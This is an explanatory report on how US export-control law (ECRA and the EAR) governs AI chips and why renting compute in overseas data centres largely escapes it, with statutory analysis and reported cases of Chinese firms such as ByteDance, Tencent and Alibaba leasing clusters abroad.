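# Gaps in US export-control law for governing AI computing power

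## What does US export-control law control?

United States export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may have them, and for what purpose. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) lists defence articles, certain nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military applications, among the controlled items. Chips for artificial intelligence are dual-use goods, which are controlled mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

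Since October 2022, US export controls have been the main American instrument for limiting China's access to the computing power behind AI. They treat computing power as goods that cross borders. But many AI developers rent time on chips in someone else's data centre and send their work there over a network, instead of taking delivery of the chips. The text of the law is about moving goods, so it fits this arrangement badly.

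### Why governments control chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers using a very large body of text or other data. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding, but Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a single chip would have needed some 1,200 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which would take four weeks at full theoretical speed. In practice, they run at well under half that speed because they wait for data and for each other, so ten weeks is a more realistic estimate.

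A government that wants to slow a rival's AI work can control chips more easily than algorithms, data or engineers. Researchers publish their algorithms, anyone can copy data, and engineers change employers. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, and a large training run needs thousands of them, along with a building and power supply large enough to run them. Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of them with machinery from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

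The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its security case in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said that models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and could make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. BIS added that China's government was pursuing these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS is therefore concerned about the military use of models, but it controls the chips used to train them. This works as long as anyone who wants such a model has to obtain the chips.

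### The statute

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Its most important definition, in section 4801 of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, is that of an "item", which means "a commodity, software, or technology". Technology includes information, on paper or not, needed to develop, produce or use an item. So an H100 chip is a commodity, the code that runs on it is software, and its design files are technology. The definition does not mention services.

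Congress then named three things that can happen to an item:

- An **export** is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". It is also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, so an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague on a work visa has exported them.
- A **reexport** is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
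- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The chip can stay bolted in its rack. It only has to be abroad.

Congress defined "item" and "in-country transfer" with the word "means", which normally makes a definition complete, but it defined "export" and "reexport" with "includes", which normally leaves some room for cases the definition doesn't list. How far those two definitions extend becomes an open question when the chip stays where it is and only its customer is in China.

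Section 4812 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*, divides the power to control into two parts. Paragraph (a)(1) covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of any kind of item subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". Under subsection (c), the controls apply whatever form the deal takes, so a company cannot avoid them by passing chips to a subsidiary or a joint venture instead of selling them.

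Paragraph (a)(2) covers the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, even if no item moves. "US person" here includes citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. The paragraph applies only to a closed list of subjects. The activities must relate to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical-weapon precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress amended the list in December 2022, adding only the word "security" to the last entry. The list does not include AI, though the last entry might cover an AI service for a foreign army.

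Section 4813 of the U.S. Code sets out how the Secretary of Commerce carries out export controls. The Secretary keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, requires licences and attaches conditions to them, and can notify an individual company that it needs a licence. The section ends with a catch-all power to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" that no other law prohibits. On a natural reading, this helps the Secretary use the two powers in section 4812 and does not create a third, even though the wording looks broad.

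The same section also shows that Congress knew how to regulate services. Subsection (d) requires US persons to apply for a licence before "the performance of services" relating to the weapons and nuclear projects on that closed list, even where the item itself is outside US control. ECRA contains no such provision for chips or computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its authority in much the same terms. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites section 4812 for the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and section 4813 for lists, licences and other necessary action. It also relies on ECRA's exemption from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. This exemption explains the pace of chip policy, because it allows a new control to bind exporters on the day it is published.

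### Which chips need a licence

The EAR start from the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a classification number. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. 4A090 is the matching entry for computers that contain such chips. Some products are listed under other entries for another reason, such as their encryption functions, but also match the performance of a 3A090 chip or a 4A090 computer. These products have ".z" in their number and face the same regional restrictions. An exporter checks a product's number against the destination to learn whether the shipment needs a licence.

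BIS created both entries on 7 October 2022, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule required licences for shipments of these chips and computers to China, and a further licence for certain items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The original test for a chip combined its processing speed with the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. That left an obvious way out, since a manufacturer could slow the connection and leave the arithmetic alone. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that chips outside the control could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the connection speed and rebuilt the test around a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

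$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The industry counts that step as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, and the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet usually already includes this doubling. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Both come to 4,800, the main threshold for control.

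The H100 is far above it. For the standard data-centre version Nvidia advertises about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, without the shortcut, so the right number is half of that:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

Multiplying the 16-bit speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, by 16 gives the same result. An H100 therefore has roughly 3.3 times the TPP that triggers the control.

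Buyers could get around a per-chip threshold by ordering more, smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600, for example, add up to 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic circuitry. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the strictest control, 3A090.a, if its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that threshold if its area is less than about 270 square millimetres. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use for large-scale training. For many of these, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence. BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming hardware is not covered.

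The 2023 rule also extended the 2022 requirement from China and Macau to three of the EAR's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a high risk of diversion.

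An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. Applications are free, because section 4815 of the U.S. Code forbids fees, and Congress said it hoped the government would generally decide them within 30 days. For China and the most capable chips, the policy was a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had Nvidia's H200 in mind, but the H100 also falls below both limits. The new policy comes with heavy conditions. The chip must be on sale in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the shipments, and the total sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

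The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still face a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of receiving an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

### Uses, users and foreign-made chips

That treatment of subsidiaries comes from another set of rules in the EAR, under which the licence requirement depends on who will use an item or what they will do with it. After seeing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, BIS expanded the requirement on 17 November 2023. Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced computing items to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the items were going somewhere else. BIS restated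 the requirement on 31 May 2026 because companies had lost track of which rules still applied after it declined to enforce a broader framework in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

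Many of these controls apply only where the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. Under the EAR, that includes awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge, and BIS may infer such awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A distributor who deliberately avoids asking why a new trading company wants 2,000 servers may therefore still have "knowledge". BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt questions, and added five in 2023. But a seller does not violate a control that requires knowledge if it asks, gets a plausible answer and has no reason to doubt that answer.

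There remains the awkward fact that most of these chips come from Taiwan. A chip that travels from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre never touches American soil, and BIS needs some ground for treating it as subject to US jurisdiction. The EAR provide two:

1. Under the **foreign direct product rule**, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on equipment made with them. Chip designers and chip factories nearly everywhere use American design software and American machinery, so for advanced chips this covers almost everything. A foundry outside the United States that makes chips for certain companies on the Entity List needs a BIS licence to deliver them. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim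 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes.
2. Under the **de minimis** rule, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The usual share is 25 per cent, falling to 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations, and for some sensitive content BIS allows no minimum at all.

Both doctrines greatly increase the range of items BIS can control, without adding to the kinds of acts it can control. Whether a control is based on an item's classification number, its end use, its buyer or the origin of the factory's tools, BIS's power over items applies only when someone exports a chip, reexports it, or changes its use or user within a foreign country. It therefore does not cover a server that passes from one American company to another within Texas. Even the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued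 to address remote access, applies its licence requirement to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips to overseas data centres.

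## Why is renting a controlled chip not an export?

A company that rents time on an H100 receives the results of the chip's calculations, while the chip stays in someone else's building. Since 2009 BIS has treated the sale of those calculations as a service, and the EAR mostly regulate items rather than services. This position comes from three letters BIS wrote between 2009 and 2014 in reply to questions about cloud computing. All three are older than ECRA, and none concerned AI.

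### The advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS applies its regulations to facts an enquirer describes. In October 2008 someone asked BIS for one about companies that let customers store data or run programs over the internet on networks of computers. Customers supplied their own data and connected with software that was generally open source. The companies could not see what applications their customers were running.

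The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in January that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Congress later used the same three nouns to define an "item" in ECRA. If the user receives no item, there is no export to license. The bureau added that a provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

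The enquirer also asked who was responsible if a customer took controlled data, or the results of a computation, out of the system. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter because the customer gets the main benefit of such an export. But the EAR defined an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad could not be the exporter either. Under BIS's reasoning, an export by such a customer therefore had no exporter unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this reasoning hard to reconcile with the usual concepts of export law.

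The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the second letter, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* index as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", in January 2011. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. BIS said that a provider did not need licences for foreign technicians who maintained its servers and might see customers' controlled files, because under the 2009 letter the provider was not the exporter of those files. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two letters put the burden of compliance on the user and covered only a limited range of situations.

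The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The enquirer described an online shop whose customers run programs on the shop's server and never download them. BIS answered that a foreign customer sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. Foreign officials could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server without a licence, although some officials would have needed one to obtain a copy. BIS also found no reexport when officials remotely used a copy that had been lawfully exported to a private operator abroad. Of the situations in the letters, this is the closest to renting a chip in a foreign data centre, and BIS still looked only at whether the copy moved.

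Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that someone who runs Photoshop on a distant server uses it exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. The objection applies at least as well to chips, since a model trained on rented H100s is the same as one trained on purchased H100s. An owner can also resell the chip, take it apart or use it in secret, and nobody can cut the owner off, but these advantages are secondary for training a model. The objection shows that the rule fits its purpose poorly, but not that BIS misread it, because the EAR regulate what happens to an item rather than who benefits from it.

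### One rental, from Beijing to Malaysia

Suppose a company based and owned in Singapore puts H100s in a Malaysian data centre, and an AI developer in Beijing rents 1,000 of them for three months. The company provides only the computing power, and the developer runs its own software on it. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

| Step | What moves | Is it an item? |
|---|---|---|
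| The chips travel from Taiwan to Malaysia | The chips | Yes, a commodity, and the journey is a reexport |
| The developer signs up and pays | A contract and money | No |
| The provider sends login details | A password or digital key | Not by itself |
| The developer installs a program to connect | Usually open-source software | Yes, but published software is not subject to the EAR |
| The developer uploads its code and training data | Files, from Beijing to Malaysia | The code is software and some of the data may be technology, but both travel away from China |
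| The chips train the model | Nothing leaves the data centre | The chips are items, but they stay in their racks |
| The developer downloads the model | A file of numbers, from Malaysia to Beijing | Possibly software or technology |

The chips cross a border only at the start, when the developer in Beijing may not yet be involved. Until November 2026, that shipment generally needed no licence if the buyer was a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent. So often nobody had to apply to BIS at any stage.

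The EAR's restriction on passwords and keys does not cover the login to a rented server. It applies when the sender knows that the password or key will release controlled technology or software without the required authorisation, and the login releases neither. The developer can use the chip for three months without learning anything about how Nvidia designed it.

The case for calling the rental an export is stronger when a Chinese customer downloads the model it trained, because that file does go to China. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. Whether US law covers the file depends on whether it counts as software or technology, and on whether BIS has jurisdiction over something a Chinese company made abroad with its own code. Even if it does, BIS would be controlling the finished model, not the rental.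 Under the 2009 letter, the provider would not be responsible for the download either.

If the Singaporean company instead shipped its servers to Beijing and leased them to the developer there for three months, that would be a reexport to China. Both deals are rentals in ordinary speech, but only the second moves the chip, and ECRA applies to the movement of an item whatever the commercial arrangement.

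### What the letters left under control

In 2009 BIS warned that a cloud provider still exports software if it sends the customer a program that is subject to the EAR. The same goes for manuals, instructions and consulting that contain controlled technology and are not public. The National Law Review cautioned that some platforms load software into the memory of the user's own computer to make the service faster, perhaps without the user noticing. Doing so transmits software, even if all the heavy computing happens elsewhere.

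Even where no item moves, a US person needs a licence to perform a service that they know will directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, including China, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS confirmed in 2009 that this rule applies to computing services. It would bind an American engineer on the Singaporean company's staff, but not the company itself. The knowledge requirement limits the rule in practice, because a provider that cannot see its customers' programs will seldom know that one of them is designing a missile. BIS also reminded the enquirer that the Treasury Department's sanctions, which are a separate body of law, may require a licence for services to particular countries or people.

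The 2009 letter also discusses an early control on remote use. License Exception APP let companies export some powerful computers without an individual licence, on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them, "either physically or computationally". The enquirer argued that this condition made no sense in a cloud, where software sends each job to whatever machine is free. BIS agreed in part. It dropped the condition where users might be on several machines at once and nobody could tell which, but kept it where the cloud operator could identify access to an individual machine, even though the service itself was outside the EAR.

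So BIS was already willing to regulate remote access as a condition on the movement of hardware. It did so again in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales of chips such as the H200 to China. The terms in the Federal Register require the recipient to screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. The practical difficulty that BIS accepted in 2009 has mostly disappeared for large AI jobs, because a developer who trains on 1,000 chips for three months typically reserves particular servers, and the operator knows which ones.

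A condition of this kind has to be attached to a licence or a licence exception, so a chip that could be shipped to Malaysia without either carried no conditions.

### Do the statute's words force this reading?

BIS wrote the letters nine, seven and four years before Congress passed ECRA, so they cannot settle what the Act means. The previous export statute had lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents kept the EAR in force under an emergency-powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In the letters, BIS explained what its own rules covered and did not say that Congress had denied it the power to cover more.

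ECRA's wording comes close to ruling out computing capacity as an "item". The definition in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* is limited to commodities, software and technology, and computing time is none of these. The older statute was slightly broader. As printed in the U.S. Code (2014), it counted "training or technical services" as a form of technology, but only as a way of passing on know-how about goods. A customer who rents an H100 gets no such know-how, so even that wording would have done little to cover the rental.

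The other claim is that renting out a chip never involves a controlled movement of it. The statute leaves more room to dispute this, though the term "export" is not a very promising basis for doing so. Its definition could cover some unlisted cases, but the listed ones all involve something leaving the United States or the release of technology or source code. Neither happens when a chip stays in Malaysia and only its customer changes.

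An in-country transfer is a better candidate, because it requires only a change in end use or end user, and the chip can stay where it is. Suppose the Malaysian servers render films for a Korean studio in March and train a language model for a Beijing developer in April. The servers arguably have a new use and a new user. BIS did not consider in-country transfers in its 2009 or 2014 letters, so this argument does not directly contradict them.

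Calling the developer a new end user raises two difficulties. The first is that the EAR define an end user as a person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and the developer receives nothing. BIS could rewrite that definition because it is in the regulations. The second is the Act's phrase "within the same foreign country", which BIS cannot rewrite. If the phrase refers to where the chip is, the rental satisfies it. If it refers to where the change of user takes place, a switch from a Korean customer to a Chinese one is not obviously a change within Malaysia.

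The argument from end use avoids most of this, because the computing happens in Malaysia wherever the customer is. A provider might reply that its use of the chips has not changed, because it bought them to run a cloud service and still runs one. That reply seems weaker the more specific the original purpose was. It also implies that even a switch from films to weapons design would not change the chips' end use.

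Another worry is scale, because a large provider constantly gains and loses customers, and each change might count as a transfer. But a transfer only needs a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one, so BIS could limit the requirement to large amounts of computing and particular customers. In November 2026 it did roughly that, by requiring a licence when an overseas data centre that already has the chips begins supplying significant volumes of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies.

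If the provider meant to serve Beijing from the first day, there is no later change to license, so BIS would have to act on the original shipment. The U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* section supports this fairly directly. It tells the Secretary of Commerce to list end uses that threaten national security and to restrict exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items for those uses. The chip seller would need a license if it knew what the chips were for.

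The last of the Secretary's powers listed in that section is a catch-all for "any other action" necessary to carry out the subchapter. A court would probably read it as support for the powers Congress did grant, not as a new power over services. The clause is therefore probably a weak basis for a general licence for rentals, though someone could argue that such a licence is necessary because chip controls fail if China can rent the chips it cannot buy. The clause could plausibly justify record-keeping or customer checks by a company that has received controlled chips, and another paragraph lets the Secretary require any information necessary to carry out the controls.

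History also gives the narrow reading some support. When Congress wrote ECRA in 2018, BIS had been telling industry for nine years, in letters to individual enquirers, that cloud computing was outside the EAR. Congress did nothing to change that, and BIS still listed the letters on its website in December 2020. Courts sometimes infer from Congress's silence that it accepted an agency's view. The inference is weak here, though, because BIS had not put its view in a regulation and few members of Congress are likely to have read the letters.

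The narrow reading is therefore right about rentals as such, but BIS went further than it had to if it meant that export law can never apply to chips used for cloud computing. ECRA gives BIS no general power to license the sale of computing, but it does give BIS a respectable argument for licensing chips abroad according to who will use them. That argument relies on the chip's use being an in-country transfer, which can only happen in a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip in Virginia rented by a customer in Beijing.

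### What Congress has heard

BIS's public position stayed the same until late 2026. In January, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reported that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that it was "perfectly legal" under US law for Chinese entities to use restricted technology through clouds in third countries.

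Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that a manufacturer who provides advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US law, according to a July 2026 letter to him published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). His statement covers a front company that receives the chips, but doesn't address whether a data centre may keep the chips and let the same company use them.

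Members of Congress have been blunter about the agency's powers. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on chips under US jurisdiction. The announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), also makes the more cautious claim that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. The second claim does not imply the first, because a statute can give an agency power over something without mentioning it, as ECRA does with AI chips.

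The House passed its version of RASA by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add a separate definition of "remote access" to ECRA. Opponents of a broad reading of current law can fairly argue that Congress would not need a new definition if the old ones were enough. But legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and courts are wary of using a later Congress's proposals to interpret an earlier Congress's law. Supporters of RASA do not all describe it the same way. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank IAPS, says the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority over cloud services, while Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) refers to a "perceived" loophole.

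### How a court might decide

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges usually accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency formed it early and has held it consistently.

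This appears to weaken the case for a broader reading of ECRA. BIS could no longer win simply by showing that "in-country transfer" is ambiguous and that its interpretation is reasonable. Judges also give weight to an agency's consistency, which might count against BIS because from 2009 until 2026 it told companies that providing computing capacity was outside its rules.

However, *Loper Bright* may matter less for export controls than for most regulation. The Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, and ECRA exempts BIS's work from that law's provisions on judicial review. A company that sues BIS directly must usually argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, which is much harder to prove. FedEx tried this after BIS held carriers liable for helping to export goods illegally even when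 they did not know what was in the parcels. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge because FedEx had not shown that BIS had plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress. A licence requirement based on the end use of chips abroad would have a good chance of surviving the same test, though a requirement for every sale of cloud computing would be more vulnerable.

A provider could also raise the question in its defence if the government tried to punish it. In a criminal case, it would benefit from the rule that judges resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Rentals that began before November 2026 would be especially hard for the government to punish. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's recent assertions about the legal status of such arrangements "contestable", and a provider accused of breaking the law in 2024 could cite the 2009 letter and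 say it did what BIS had told the industry it could do.

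## How do Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy?

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips within months of the first controls. They first bought small amounts of computing time through resellers. By 2026 they were reserving whole clusters abroad, each with thousands of linked chips, under contracts worth billions of dollars. Neither customers nor providers had to report rentals to BIS, so most public information comes from journalists using anonymous sources, trade records and leaked company papers.

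### The first reports

In March 2023, five months after BIS introduced the controls, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting time on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100. The newspaper's sources were iFlytek employees. The same article reported that SenseTime, a facial-recognition company also on the list, was buying restricted parts through intermediaries rather than renting them.

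Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology through the cloud, a figure that Tan (2026) also gives in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. Reuters had read more than 50 tender documents, in which Chinese public bodies announce what they want to buy. Four of the buyers named Amazon's cloud service, which they reached through Chinese resellers. The sums were small. Shenzhen University, for example, paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an account with access to A100s and H100s, enough at the prices of the time to rent a single H100 for roughly a year.

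Entrepreneurs were already installing servers abroad with Chinese customers in mind. *China Gains Secret Access to Nvdia Microchips by Renting Computers* (2024), an anonymous repost of a news story, describes a former bitcoin miner, Derek Aw, whose company put more than 300 servers into a Brisbane data centre in June 2024.

### Whole clusters abroad

Chinese companies sometimes send staff abroad to use the chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and carry the results home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Legally, carrying the drives differs little from uploading and downloading the same files.

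In November 2025, the Journal traced another deal from the chip designer to the final customer. Nvidia sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H100, to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres built them into 32 racks and sold the racks for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. PC Gamer reported that the chips "made their way to China", but according to Tom's Hardware a company in Jakarta operates them, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

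The Chinese server maker Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill* notes that Indosat reportedly bought the servers only after it had signed up INF Tech. So the chips had a Chinese user before they left the factory, and no rule then required a licence on that ground alone.

Tan argues that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026, but it understates what the cluster can do. A Blackwell B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so INF Tech's chips match the computing power of about 5,750 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which are H100s with slower connections.

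ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly planned a much larger deal. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Journal report that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. By the same conversion that is about 90,000 H100s, over five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. ByteDance planned to use them for research outside China and for customers worldwide. Aolani would own and operate the cluster, but it had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was paying for the rest. Nvidia said that ByteDance could lawfully use the cluster if the builders followed the export rules. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, and has reportedly rented chips from Oracle in the United States, according to TweakTown's *Loophole*.

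Tencent, the company behind WeChat, has spread its rentals more widely. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, Tan writes. A year later the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Tencent would use 6,000 of the newer GB300 chips in Indonesia. The supplier is Nscale, a British company with about $3 billion in leases to Chinese customers, including ByteDance, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

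According to Tan, many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. AI chips become outdated quickly, so a customer with such a contract can use a chip for most of its useful life, while the provider still owns and maintains it.

### Megaspeed

Alibaba's largest known arrangement is with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* showed from trade records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Bloomberg later reported that it had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) separates two allegations that news coverage often conflates: that Megaspeed rented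 chips to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that it smuggled some of the hardware into China.

The evidence for rental is good. Reuters obtained 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 with a total value of $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. A frequent customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the main entries, and some of them fit together closely:

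- Apex's refundable deposits included $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million each. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay Aivres about $3.2 million each for 249 GB300 modules. If the systems are comparable, Alibaba's deposits covered the whole price of the hardware.
- One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. The subsidiary also ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres.
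- Another agreement gives Apex 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is rated at 180 petaflops for dense 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 × 180 = 44,820, so this looks like the 249 modules from Aivres.

These matches suggest, but do not prove, that Megaspeed bought particular machines to fill particular Alibaba orders. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained US licences. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that the records do not show any hardware reaching China.

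Even without smuggling, the arrangement may have broken the 2023 rule on shipments to companies headquartered in China. Grunewald writes that New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If Megaspeed was really run from China, the shipments to it needed licences, even though renting out the chips afterwards did not. The New York Times noted that serving Chinese customers remotely is not necessarily illegal, but can be if the company providing the service is acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

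The evidence for smuggling is weaker. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find some 50,000 others. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published a count for those warehouses, so outsiders cannot check this. It is also odd that chips would sit unused in warehouses when Megaspeed's customers had paid billions in advance.

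The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

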